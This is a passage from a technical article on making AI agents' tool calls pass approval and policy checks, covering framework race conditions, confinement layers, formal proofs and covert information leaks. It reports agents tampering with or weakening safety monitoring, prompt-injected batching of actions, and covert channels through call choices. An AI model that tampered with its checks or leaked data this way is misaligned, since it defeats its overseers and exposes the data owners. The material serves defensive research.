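Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out which actions take effect during the pause for approval. All 577 actions running in the same step as the approval request did. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, and neither did any of the 363 that came after the approval on its own branch. A developer who lays out the workflow by hand can therefore avoid the problem by placing every consequential action after the approval. That's harder when the model chooses the calls and the framework runs them in parallel. In that case, the developer can make the agent run one call at a time, though this is somewhat slower.

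The table shows which controls failed in each framework. "Yes" means that Khan reproduced the failure in at least one configuration.

| Framework | Parallel action ran during the pause | Finished action ran again on resuming | Action took effect after cancellation | Action took effect after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
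| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before actions | Not tested | Yes | No, but it reported the timeout only after the action |

The differences between frameworks suggest that most of these failures are avoidable. Both versions of LangGraph restart an interrupted piece of work from its beginning, so anything it did before the pause happens twice. Three other frameworks keep a record of finished work and don't repeat it. The OpenAI Agents SDK doesn't let developers set its timeout on a tool it can't interrupt.

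Whether a cancelled tool call stops depends on details that an operator is unlikely to know. In Khan's Python tests, the tools that kept running after cancellation were on separate worker threads, while ordinary asynchronous tools stopped cleanly in every test. In JavaScript, even asynchronous tools kept running.

Replacing the framework with a heavier one solves only part of the problem. Khan also tested Temporal, an engine that records each completed activity so that a workflow can survive a crash. Temporal didn't repeat finished work, but a parallel action still ran while the workflow waited for approval.

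### How often models trigger the failure

Khan then ran four live models through LangGraph on three tasks, with 300 runs per model. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek.

Khan chose the three tasks behind these figures because they tend to produce the pattern. Across all ten tasks, GPT-4o produced it 14% of the time and Claude 4%.

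The test program also guaranteed a leak whenever a model issued a consequential call, such as a deletion, in the same turn as a harmless lookup. This was because the program ran the consequential action on one branch and the approval request on another. If a developer had put the approval directly before the deletion, the deletion would have waited. The 215 runs therefore show how often these models issue such calls together on tasks that encourage it. They don't measure how often unauthorised actions happen in real deployments.

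In ordinary work, models rarely mixed harmless lookups with consequential calls in the same turn. Khan recorded 431 turns with tool calls from GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline customer service episodes. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time. They issued at least one consequential call in 71 turns, none of which included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o combined two or more consequential calls in nine of its 52 turns with such calls, and Claude never did.

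That habit disappears when a task calls for two independent actions. Khan gave GPT-4o five tasks of this kind, such as deploying software and notifying the team, and it issued both actions together in all 500 runs. In τ-bench, the reference solutions need at least two consequential actions in 45 of the 115 retail tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks. An attacker can also get a model to issue actions together. An instruction injected into a support ticket did so in 95 of 100 runs with GPT-4o, but in only seven with Claude and none with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

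Khan also searched public bug trackers and found thirteen direct reports of related failures. None described an action taking effect while somebody was deciding whether to approve it. The approval failure is easy to reproduce, but there is little evidence so far that it has hurt anyone.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small separate program that decides when each action may go ahead. The developer puts a wrapper of about 20 lines around the tools, and a call then works like this:

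1. The wrapper sends SoundGate the identity of the run, a key that names the action, such as `refund:1182`, and whether the action needs approval.
2. SoundGate refuses if someone has cancelled the run or rejected this action, or if it has already released the same action once.
3. If the action needs approval, SoundGate holds it until a decision arrives. Otherwise it releases the action immediately.
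4. The wrapper performs the action only after a release.

The framework's branches still race, but a branch that gets ahead now has only a pending request. If a cancelled tool keeps running on its worker thread, SoundGate refuses the action when the tool later requests it.

SoundGate holds individual actions rather than the whole run. If the retailer marks only the refund as needing approval, the email still goes out while the refund is on hold. Someone has to decide which actions belong together and mark all of them.

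If the developer's code creates a new key each time it retries a refund, SoundGate can't recognise the repeat and may release the refund twice. If two different refunds share a key, SoundGate refuses the second one. Sharing a key is the safer mistake because customers complain about missing refunds.

SoundGate blocked every failure that Khan had reproduced in the six frameworks, and none of the 1,200 live runs leaked an action when it was in place. In 20 τ-bench retail episodes, it released all 20 legitimate changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. The sample is small, but the delay is trivial compared with a model's response time.

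### What the proofs assume

Khan used a proof tool called Verus to verify the rules in SoundGate's decision logic for one request at a time. Khan also used a model checker to explore every order in which requests, decisions and cancellations could arrive, up to about 75 million distinct states. A further proof extended the result to any number of runs and keys.

These results concern a mathematical model of SoundGate. To connect the model to the real program, Khan ran both on the same 12 million random operations and found no difference. This is strong testing, but it is not a proof about the program itself. Random testing and model checking also exposed two mistakes that ordinary tests had missed, one of which could release the same action twice.

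In the notation above, all of this supports R ⊆ P. The other half, that every tool submits its action and waits for the release, is an assumption. Khan states it explicitly and also assumes that the approver is honest. SoundGate rejects forged approvals by checking a code computed with a secret key, but it would accept a valid approval from someone who had stolen the key.

### Leaving no other route

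The table ranks several methods that can make the assumption more reliable, from weakest to strongest. The second and fourth each build on the method in the row above.

| Method | What it covers | What it leaves uncovered | What happens to a tool nobody wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrap each tool by convention | The tools that developers remembered | Everything else | It runs unchecked |
| Also scan the code for unwrapped calls | Direct calls to functions on a list | Calls chosen at run time, and calls inside other people's libraries | It runs unchecked unless the scan finds it |
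| Block every network route except the one to the gate | The confined process's network traffic | Files, shared memory and messages to other local programs | Its connection fails |
| Also restrict files and local channels in the kernel | The remaining channels, where the rules forbid them | Channels the rules leave open, and flaws in the kernel | Its forbidden operations fail |
| Run the agent in a virtual machine with a monitor at the boundary | Files, network traffic and terminal traffic that cross the boundary | Changes inside the machine, and traffic to the model's provider | Its effects reach the monitor like any others |

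Wrappers check every tool call only if developers never forget to add one. *AgentKernel* compares such a guard to a software library, which works only for programs that call it, whereas every program has to go through an operating system's kernel. A scan of the code catches some accidental omissions, but a developer can't expect it to find a call whose target is determined at runtime.

The third row is the big improvement because a mistake now causes a visible failure. If the retailer forgets to wrap a new email tool, the tool can't connect to the mail server, and somebody notices the first time it runs. With wrappers alone, the email goes out and nobody learns that the check was missing.

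Khan tested two ways to restrict the network, both of which work only on Linux. One puts the tool and the gate in a network with no outside connections. The other attaches rules to the tool's process, and the kernel blocks any connection except the one to the gate. Khan prefers the second where the kernel supports it, because it needs no change to the network's layout.

SoundGate returns only a verdict, and the wrapper then performs the action. A process that can reach only SoundGate therefore can't send an email, even after SoundGate approves it. Khan's confined tests had no outside services to reach, so this problem didn't arise, but a real deployment would need something outside the confined process to send the message.

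In AgentBouncer, from Joos and Pradel, the kernel permits connections only to a proxy and within the development environment, and the proxy forwards requests that pass the check. The check can use the full contents of web requests, but for other connections it receives only the destination's name and port number, which is very little information to base a decision on.

Network rules don't stop a tool from writing to a shared folder that another program acts on. Khan tested three such channels with a stand-in tool: a file write, a connection to another local program, and shared memory. All three worked until Khan added rules that made the kernel block them. Banning all file writes would break many useful tools, so Khan also tested a rule that allows writing only in one work folder.

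Kernel checks need a hook that can block an operation. According to *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), only Linux Security Module hooks run before a sensitive operation completes and can block it. A monitor that uses the other hook types the paper describes can observe an operation and raise an alarm, but can't block it. *ContractWarden* (2026) lists file, process and socket operations among those the security modules cover. ActPlane, the kernel-level system from Zheng and colleagues, catches an action inside a script only if the action triggers one of its hooks.

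A virtual machine removes most of the need to list routes one by one. In Kairos, a tool call and a script written by the agent reach the monitor as the same kind of file or network operation. Hempel and colleagues state three guarantees that hold even if the agent is completely hostile: every effect that leaves the machine passes the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and nobody outside observes a refused effect.

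Those guarantees hold only if the monitored channels are the only ones, the host and the monitor work correctly, and the company that supplies the model doesn't cooperate with the attacker. Kairos logs traffic to that company but always lets it through, because the agent can't run without the model. Kairos also doesn't monitor the virtual machine's system disk, which holds the agent's tools and credentials. The guarantees don't cover whether the monitor releases the right effects.

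### A checklist of effects

An operator still needs to know which routes around the check to look for. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a gate that requires separate permission for the call itself, each important field in it, and the exact change it will make. The paper divides effects into seven families and pairs each with a test that tries to get around the gate. Operators of other systems can use this list as a checklist.

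| Family | What has to pass the check | What the bypass test should find |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Writing, deleting, moving and generating files | Direct file functions and helper programs fail or go through the check |
| Shell and processes | The command, its settings, its working folder and its sandbox rules | Raw command text from an untrusted source doesn't run |
| Network and APIs | The address, recipient and type of request | A different client program needs the same permission |
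| Code repositories | Patches, branches, pull requests and changes to automated workflows | A patch approved for one version of the code can't run on another |
| Memory | Storing, retrieving, summarising and repairing saved information | Reading a note with no current record of its origin fails |
| Other agents and bots | The agent that receives the task, the task itself and its permissions | Text passed to another agent counts as untrusted again |
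| Packages and automated builds | Dependencies, package sources, workflows and install scripts | Install scripts and workflows can't act without their own permission |

Kernel and network rules are most useful for the first three families. They work poorly for memory, because the kernel can block a write to a notes file but has no record of whether the text came from the user or from a malicious web page. The last two families need checks in places that an operator may not think of as tools. A retailer could check every call to its email, refund and database tools and still forget that its agent's saved notes will influence what the agent does next week.

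Santos-Grueiro tested the gate on 400 coding episodes. The agent completed 231 tasks safely, and no unauthorised action got through. Most of the other episodes ended because the software couldn't parse the model's output or because the proposed change had no authorisation. This result covers only effects routed through the gate, as Santos-Grueiro acknowledges, so an action that bypassed it wouldn't be counted.

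An audit that looks only at tools can miss unchecked paths to the system. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, describes a gateway built into the kernel of an experimental operating system. Son first claimed that all 123 paths from an agent to the system went through the gateway, but later rebuilt the test, found 59 paths, of which the gateway checked 43, and withdrew the claim. Ten of the other 16 needed no check, because they only read descriptive information or touched no protected resource. The remaining six could fetch or store data and exchange messages without being checked. These six gaps were in the system calls beneath the 20 registered tools, all of which passed the new test.

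## Tampering, timing gaps and proofs of correctness

Checking every tool call is useless if the agent can rewrite the policy behind the check. Anderson also required the checking mechanism to resist tampering and to be small enough for people to verify. Agents make both requirements harder to meet. They also make an old timing problem worse, because a lot can change between when somebody approves an action and when it runs.

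### What the agent must not be able to change

Protecting only the policy engine leaves most of the decision process exposed, because the engine relies on facts from other sources and on other software to enforce its decisions.

| What needs protecting | What a change could do | Where it often is |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Permit a call that the company forbade | In the project folder, or in a cloud account that the user administers |
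| Attribute sources | Make a confidential file count as public | In a document store that the user can edit |
| Credentials | Let a script call the payment company directly | In a file that the user's programs can read |
| Approvals | Let the agent approve its own request | In a dialog or web session on the user's computer |
| Logs and counters | Hide a violation or reset a daily cap | In files that belong to the user's account |
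| Settings | Put the policy in a test mode that blocks nothing | In the harness's configuration file |

An agent that runs under its user's account can often reach several of these. Operating systems mostly grant permissions to accounts, so a program usually has the same permissions as the user who started it. If a developer can edit the harness's settings, the agent's shell can too. Li and colleagues found that coding agents run with the user's full authority by default. Tampering doesn't require an attacker, since an agent that keeps looking for a way to finish its task may treat a restrictive setting as an obstacle. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

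The obvious remedy is to run the policy engine under a different account or on a different machine, and to make policy changes require a login that the agent's session doesn't have. Logs can go to a server that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent edit old ones. These measures are routine in a large company but more awkward for a developer who administers their own laptop and has to give up some convenience to keep the agent out.

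Separation inside a single program is much weaker. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) present a policy language and monitor for agents. The agent may request tool calls but may not change the policy, register values or issue approvals. Agenra enforces this boundary through object identity inside a Python process, which they acknowledge doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. The boundary may be adequate for an agent that can only request listed tools, but not for one that can run its own code in the same process.

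Legitimate policy changes need protection too. *Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two administrators, A and B, who must both approve any change to the group. A proposes removing B. If the software counts approvals under the proposed membership, A's vote alone is enough to remove B. The software therefore has to apply the rules that were in force before the proposal. The same precaution makes sense when an agent drafts a policy change that would give it more authority.

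### When something changes after the approval

Suppose the purchasing clerk's agent asks to email `quote.pdf` to a vendor. A supervisor opens the file, finds nothing confidential and approves. Before the email is sent, another branch of the agent's work saves the price list under the same name. The email tool opens the file again when it sends the message, so the vendor gets the price list.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It can affect the recipient as well. If the supervisor approves an email to a contact called "Harbour Supplies", somebody can change the address stored under that name before the email goes out. Garfinkel's system-call monitor had the same weakness with file names, but the gap between check and use was usually a tiny fraction of a second. When a person has to approve an action, the gap can last for hours.

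Agenra approves a stored value instead of a file name, so changing the file later doesn't change what was approved. Each tool result gets a fixed identity that the agent can refer to but not alter. An approval covers one operation on particular values, and the monitor uses it up before the tool runs. If the agent edits an approved summary, the new version has a new identity and needs a new approval. A regenerated summary also needs a new approval, even if its text is identical, which is stricter than necessary but easy to check.

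If the mail server reports a failure, the approval is still used up and the reviewer has to approve the email again. This is annoying but safer, since the email may have gone out anyway.

### Binding an approval to one action

Fixing the contents of a request doesn't fix the facts that justified it. An account may run out of money or an approver may withdraw. Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, specify how to tie an approval to those facts as well. In their example, a finance department authorises a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, to an approved recipient called Alice:

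1. The agent fills in every detail of the transfer: 7,500 USDC to Alice, from a named account, on a named network, with a fee of at most 25. It can't leave anything to choose later.
2. The software puts the request into a standard format and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes.
3. Two policies evaluate the request. The root policy caps transfers at 10,000. The operational policy lowers the cap to 9,000, and can add restrictions but not remove any.
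4. The policies also require evidence that Alice is on the recipient list, that the account has enough money and that enough people have approved. Missing, unknown, expired or conflicting evidence blocks the transfer.
5. The software records the decision with fingerprints of the request, the evidence and the state of the account. The record also includes the policy versions and the period for which the decision is valid. It doesn't authorise anyone to do anything.
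6. A separate component checks the record and issues a grant for this one transfer.
7. When the transfer is about to run, the software checks the conditions again. It then marks the grant as consumed and makes the transfer in one indivisible step.

Let x be the approved request and x′ the one about to run. Let v and v′ be the policy versions at the two times, s and s′ the evidence and account state, and h the hash function. The main conditions at step 7 are

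h(x′) = h(x), v′ = v, h(s′) = h(s), t₁ ≤ t′ ≤ t₂, g = issued

Here t′ is the current time, t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of the valid period, and g is the status of the grant. If someone changes the recipient from Alice to Bob, h(x′) no longer equals h(x) and the software refuses the request. If the approval has expired, the time condition or the evidence check fails. If 32 copies of the request arrive together, the first to succeed uses up the grant and the other 31 fail.

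Step 7 has to be indivisible because a second check followed by a separate payment would only shorten the gap. A database can check a balance and move money in a single transaction, but an email server or an outside payment company usually can't take part in the retailer's transaction. Wu and colleagues require a refusal whenever the software can't make the step indivisible. Read strictly, this requirement excludes many tools that agents use. For those tools, a more realistic aim is to keep the contents fixed, consume the grant before the call, and accept a small risk that some other fact changes between the check and the action.

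The conditions on account state are also strict. The example's record includes the exact balance, so an unrelated deposit would invalidate the grant even though it made the transfer safer. A new policy version would also invalidate it, even if that version is stricter and still permits the transfer. On a busy account, the software might have to repeat the decision many times before a transfer went through.

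Wu and colleagues tested a small Python implementation that handled one kind of transfer. It gave the expected result on 34 fixed inputs and in 15 checks of cases such as altered records and expired grants. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous requests tried to use one grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, a cancellation raced against a transfer, and no transfer went through after a cancellation. The transfers only changed a value in the program's memory, so the tests show that the rules can be implemented, but not that they work with a real payment system.

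### A correct answer from an incomplete policy

An approval can match the action exactly and still be based on a decision that left out a policy. Wang and colleagues, who work at the same company as Wu and colleagues, give an example. Two departments must each have a policy on an action. One permits it and the other denies it, but the software that collects policies sends the engine only the first. The engine correctly returns Allow for the policy it received.

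To prevent this, their design adds a gate after the policy engine. The gate uses an independent list of the policies each action requires, so a policy stays on the list even if the file is missing or out of date. It checks each policy's issuer, version and fingerprint. It also checks that the engine evaluated the same action people approved, and that its answer belongs to this attempt rather than an earlier one. An Allow counts only if all these checks pass.

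They tested the gate with Cedar and Open Policy Agent, another widely used policy engine. They ran 72 scenarios with each engine, producing 144 records. The gate gave the expected result in 111 of them and correctly stopped another 24 before the engine ran. The remaining nine involved unsupported features or properties that the design doesn't claim to provide. The gate admitted the action in only six of the 111, so the tests cover refusals much better than ordinary work.

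A later review found a mistake that none of the 144 records had revealed. When a reviewer deleted a required field from a valid payment request, the gate still admitted it. A separate reference implementation, meant to catch the gate's errors, also admitted the request, so comparing the two programs could not expose the mistake.

The gate also doesn't repeat the engine's work. When Wang and colleagues simulated an engine that allowed a payment over the limit, the gate could not correct that decision.

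### What a proof can establish

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including the ones that no tester thought of. It's important to be clear about what somebody has proved, because "verified" could refer to any of three claims. The retailer's refund limit illustrates them:

- The engine follows the policy. If the policy permits amounts below $500, the engine refuses a refund of exactly $500.
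- The policy expresses what its author meant. If the author meant "$500 or less", the policy is wrong, however well the engine works.
- The policy is the right one. Perhaps the limit should have been $100.

Cedar, Agenra and Tether all use Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. Tether (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) controls agents that run shell commands. The table shows how each system connects its proofs to the program that makes the decisions.

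| System | Program that makes the decisions | Main results proved | What stays trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | An engine in Rust, which developers test against a Lean model on the same inputs | In the model, a satisfied forbid policy always wins, and no request succeeds without a satisfied permit policy | The Rust code where tests haven't found a difference, and the application that supplies attributes and enforces decisions |
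| Agenra | A compiled Lean core | Usage limits hold, each approval works at most once, and certified policy changes preserve existing workflows | The Python code that translates policies and runs tools, the labels on data, the tools' behaviour and the Lean compiler |
| Tether | The Lean policy definition itself | Adding permissive rules can't override a denial, nothing can bypass a required policy, and the order of rules doesn't matter | The operating system, the tracing of commands, the network proxy, the translation of system calls into actions and the Lean compiler |

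Agenra and Tether use the Lean code directly, which removes the risk that the engine differs from the model. Cedar's approach lets its developers write a fast engine in an ordinary language, but they rely on testing to check that it matches the model. In all three systems, the proofs cover a small core and the rest of the mechanism has to be trusted, whereas Anderson wanted people to be able to analyse the whole mechanism.

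### When a wider permission breaks a workflow

Agenra's most interesting results concern policy changes. When permissions can run out, adding one can stop an agent from doing something it could do before. Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once. Agenra searches the permissions in order and counts each deletion against the first one that fits and still has uses left.

| Permissions, in order | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
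|---|---|---|
| B once; A once | Both succeed | The second fails |
| A or B once; A once | Deleting B fails | Both succeed |

In the second row, somebody has widened the first permission to cover A as well. Deleting A now uses up that permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. The change has broken a legitimate task and allowed a deletion that the old policy forbade.

Choosing permissions more cleverly can't always solve this. Suppose the agent has two single-use permissions, one to delete A or B and the other to delete A or C. If it deletes A first, the monitor has to use up one of them. The right choice depends on whether the agent will ask to delete B or C next, and the monitor doesn't have that information.

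Agenra therefore checks policy changes before anyone installs them. It looks for a proof that every sequence of calls the old policy allowed will still work under the new one. Shivakumar and colleagues tested it on 51 changes they wrote themselves, of which 21 preserved all existing workflows and 30 didn't. Agenra certified all 21 and none of the 30. This perfect score may not carry over to real policies, because the test changes were the researchers' own and Agenra can fail to certify a harmless change. The proofs also apply only when the agent makes one call at a time.

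A change can preserve existing workflows and still be unsafe. In one test, an agent had to send a report to Alice once. Raising the limit to two sends passed the check because everything that worked before still worked, but the agent could then send a second report if a reviewer approved it.

The report policy also shows how a policy can fail to enforce what its author intended. It required the email body to come from a tool called Sanitize, which keeps only a record's public fields. But it didn't restrict what the agent could pass to Sanitize, so text from an untrusted source could go through the tool and still satisfy the policy. An extra rule fixed this, but someone first had to notice that it was missing.

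### Proving properties of a whole policy

Tether runs each shell command in a disposable copy of the file system. It records the command's system calls and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as copying or uploading a file. If the policy permits the actions, Tether applies the changes to the real system. A proxy holds outgoing web requests until the policy permits them. This design also helps with timing gaps, because Tether checks the changes a command actually made and then applies those same changes.

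The policy tracks labels on files. In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a sensitive inventory over it, and repeats the upload command. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the report file now has the inventory's label.

The policy that Sistla and colleagues used in their tests has 24 rules plus long lists of exceptions, so it is hard to tell what it guarantees by reading it. They wrote down seven properties it should have and proved each one for action sequences of any length. Two of these are that data labelled secret never enters the agent's context and that an agent can't gain administrator rights after reading untrusted data. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean checks every step. People still have to read the seven statements and decide whether they cover what matters.

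Proving these properties is a good way to test whether a policy matches its author's intent, because seven statements are easier to judge than 24 interacting rules. But it can't reveal a property that nobody thought to write down. The test policy also allows any action that no rule matches, contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default. The proofs don't block anything while the agent runs, so a harmful action goes through if neither the rules nor the seven properties cover it.

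On two benchmarks of software tasks, Tether stopped all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews commands, stopped 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. When given the policy, auto mode blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also stopped fewer attacks (89.2%).

Tether's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Sistla and colleagues counted only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action, which excluded background programs and databases. They also refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks. They accept that no monitor of this kind can catch an attack that only changes the meaning of permitted work, such as malicious code in a file that the agent may edit.

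Tether's bugs were in the part that the proofs don't cover. An early version failed in 40% of trials when a second agent tried to get past it. One cause was that the tracing software missed hard links, which give a file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, the failure rate was zero. The proofs about the policy were correct throughout, but they relied on a list of actions that was sometimes incomplete.

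### When a model writes the policy

AutoCedar, the system from Vatsa and colleagues in which a model drafts Cedar policies and a verifier tests them, deals more directly with what the author meant. It breaks written requirements into small statements, and a person or another model approves each one. Software then combines the statements into floors, the requests that the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. If A(P) is the set of requests that policy P allows, F the floor and C the ceiling, the policy passes when

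F ⊆ A(P) ⊆ C

In one example, band members and the producer may download a band's tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. As a test, Vatsa and colleagues removed the embargo rule from a finished policy. The verifier found a forbidden request that the policy now allowed, in which the producer downloads a track under embargo. AutoCedar turns such a failure into an instruction to tighten the policy and includes the request as evidence. The verifier covers every request that the policy's vocabulary can describe, so passing is much stronger evidence than passing a set of test cases.

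When given floors and ceilings, AutoCedar produced a passing policy for all 221 benchmark tasks. This shows that a model with good feedback can satisfy a fixed target, but not that the target is correct. Two other tests compared AutoCedar's decisions with independent answers and with policies the same model wrote directly.

| Test | Direct generation | AutoCedar |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that match an independently written one exactly, of 200 | 132 | 178 |
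| Access requests decided correctly, of 316 | 109 | 268 |

The 316 requests came from requirements for three real applications, and most of the difference is due to one of them, a medical records system. On the other two, direct generation got 58 of 108 requests right and AutoCedar got 89.

Of the 22 runs that didn't produce a matching policy, three never finished. In the other 19, the verifier worked correctly, but a reviewer had approved the wrong target, so the policies passed every check and were still wrong. Usually the floor required the policy to allow something that the independent policy denied.

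Reviewers can easily approve some of these mistakes. The requirement that "band members may download any track" could become a test of whether the user's role is "band member", which looks right but lets a member of any band download every band's tracks. Once a reviewer accepts a vocabulary that records roles but not which band each person belongs to, no later check can find the error.

The review matters even more than it appears to from the scores. When AutoCedar builds the target itself, joining the floors together is enough to produce a policy that passes. The model that writes the final policy therefore does the easier part of the job, and the important decisions come earlier, when somebody approves the statements. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet evaluated AutoCedar with people doing that review.

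### Whether the policy is the right one

No proof or verifier can establish that the retailer should allow refunds of $500, or that Alice should receive the report. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about their list of required policies. If the list leaves out a department that has a right to object, the gate cannot detect the omission, because every check starts from the list.

Someone with authority over the money or data has to make these decisions and will sometimes get them wrong. Software can make the mistakes easier to correct. AutoCedar records which sentence in the requirements led to each approved statement. If the band decides that only an album's own producer may download it early, a reviewer can withdraw approval of the one statement this affects and keep the other approvals. AutoCedar then rebuilds the target and checks a new policy against all of it.

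## Information that leaks around the check

A company can have the right policy, a correct engine and a check on every call, and still leak confidential information. An access rule determines whether the purchasing clerk's agent may open the price list. Once the agent has read the list, the prices can influence everything it does, including calls that every rule allows.

### The confinement problem

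Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer wants the results but doesn't want the program to pass the data to its owner. A program that works badly at least leaves wrong answers as evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves none. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem and sorted the possible routes into three kinds:

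- Storage channels are places where the program can write and somebody else can read, such as a temporary file.
- Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services. The program can encode data in the amount.
- Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, the program can vary how hard it works the computer, and another program can measure the slowdown.

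The bill is the most relevant example for agents. The program's owner has to receive a copy, so nobody can simply block it. Restricting the bill's form reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Lampson thought eliminating the leak would take much more drastic measures. Noise doesn't close a covert channel either, because a program that affects the computer's speed at all can eventually get a message through with a suitable code.

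Lampson's safest rule forbids the program from calling any other program, but this is impractical. A less strict rule lets the customer determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer could fix the bill in advance with a purchase order, and the operating system could slow the program down to an agreed speed. Enforcing this rule can take a lot of resources, so a customer who can accept some leakage may prefer to limit how much information each channel carries.

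According to lecture notes from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels would be easy to close, but closing covert ones would slow the system unreasonably. Legitimate channels are much harder to close for agents, because an agent's legitimate output includes emails, search queries and code, which can hide far more data than the number on a bill.

### Implicit flows

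Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, pointed out that most access controls govern immediate access to an object and ignore where the information can go next. Denning's model gives each object a security class and specifies which classes information may flow between. Enforcing these rules is difficult because a program can reveal a value without copying it. Denning's example is a single line of code:

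`if a = 0 then b := 0`

Suppose b starts at 1, and a program sets it to 0 if a is 0 and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Anyone who can read b afterwards can work out whether a was 0, even if the program never carried out the assignment. Denning calls this an implicit flow, whereas an explicit flow transfers the value directly.

An agent creates an implicit flow if it replies to a vendor only when the quote is within the company's secret budget. The vendor can infer from silence that the quote was too high, even though no email contains the budget.

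Software can look for implicit flows in an ordinary program before it runs, because the program's text contains both branches. The check in Denning and Denning's *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* can prove that a program's public results don't depend on confidential input. An LLM has no readable branches to check, so monitors for agents rely on cautious rules such as taint tracking and the FIDES policy.

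### Why watching one run is not enough

In 1982, Goguen and Meseguer gave the standard definition of a system without such leaks and called the property noninterference. As Rushby (1992) explains it in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, a finance department doesn't interfere with a vendor if nothing the department does can change what the vendor later sees.

The formal test is to delete the secret actions and check whether anything visible changes. Let α be a sequence of actions by anyone, and let a be an action by the vendor, such as asking a question. Let reply(α, a) be the answer the vendor gets after α, and let purge(α) be α without the actions that must not affect the vendor. The system is secure if, for every α and a,

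reply(α, a) = reply(purge(α), a)

Suppose the finance department raises the secret budget for an order, and the vendor then asks when to expect a decision. Two agents might answer like this:

| Agent | Finance raises the budget, then the vendor asks | The vendor asks, with no change to the budget |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Monday" | "Monday" |
| B | "Monday" | "Tuesday" |

Agent A passes the test, while agent B reveals whether the budget went up. But when the budget goes up, a monitor observes the same events with either agent, so it can't tell them apart.

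*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes properties of a single run from properties of all the runs a system could produce. A monitor can judge access control from a single run by checking whether each operation matches the requester's rights. Noninterference depends on the full set of runs, and for some properties of this kind, even a large number of runs isn't enough to reach a verdict. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) explains that if a requirement depends on some other run existing, a monitor can never rule out that the missing run will appear later.

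Randomness makes the test harder to apply to LLMs. Goguen and Meseguer's definition assumes a deterministic system, but an LLM may answer the same question differently each time, so two different replies are weak evidence of a leak. Comparing the sets of possible replies can also mislead. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but if the system picks each of the three options equally often, its output matches the secret two times in three. A proper test of an agent would have to estimate how often it gives each reply with and without the secret.

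A system can avoid the problem by controlling what each run receives. *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021) mentions secure multi-execution, which enforces noninterference by running a program several times at different security levels. In the clerk's case, the copy of the agent that writes to vendors would never receive the price list. This requires extra model runs, and the reply can't use the price list even when the clerk wants it to.

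### What permitted calls can carry

An agent can leak information through ordinary tools. If the clerk's agent searches the web for brackets that cost less than $41, the search company receives the clerk's target price. The policy may class a search as reading, but the query is also an outgoing message. File names and the wording of emails can carry data too.

The two usual defences against such leaks are a list of approved destinations, which limits where messages can go, and a content scanner, which looks for recognisable secrets. In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) describes how a hijacked agent can get past both by hiding data in an ordinary-looking message to an approved address.

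The pattern of calls can also reveal information. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, lists leaks through the timing of calls, the length of outputs, the choice of whether to call a tool, and the choice among several acceptable summaries. The agent doesn't have to intend a leak. According to *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a website can infer an agent's private task from the choice, number, order, timing and size of its requests.

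It's easy to calculate an upper limit for the choice of calls. If an agent chooses among M permitted calls and an observer can see which one it picks, each call carries at most log₂ M bits. For n calls, the limit is

n × log₂ M

If an agent can choose among 8 permitted calls at each step, each choice conveys up to 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. A sequence of 100 calls can therefore carry 300 bits, more than enough for a 256-bit encryption key. A 16-digit card number needs 54 bits, or 18 calls. A policy that checks each call separately would allow every one of them.

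To use the full capacity, the observer has to see every call and know the code. Injected text can give the agent a code the attacker already has. The capacity is lower if the task makes some calls look suspicious, but higher if the observer can also see the arguments. For example, a refund under $500, in whole cents, has 49,999 possible values, so the amount alone could carry more than 15 bits.

*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) proves similar results for agents that exchange messages. A choice among M equally likely alternatives can carry log₂ M bits if the receiver can read it reliably, and the limits for single messages add up over a conversation. Even one bit can matter, since it can reveal whether a merger is going ahead.

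### When a refusal gives something away

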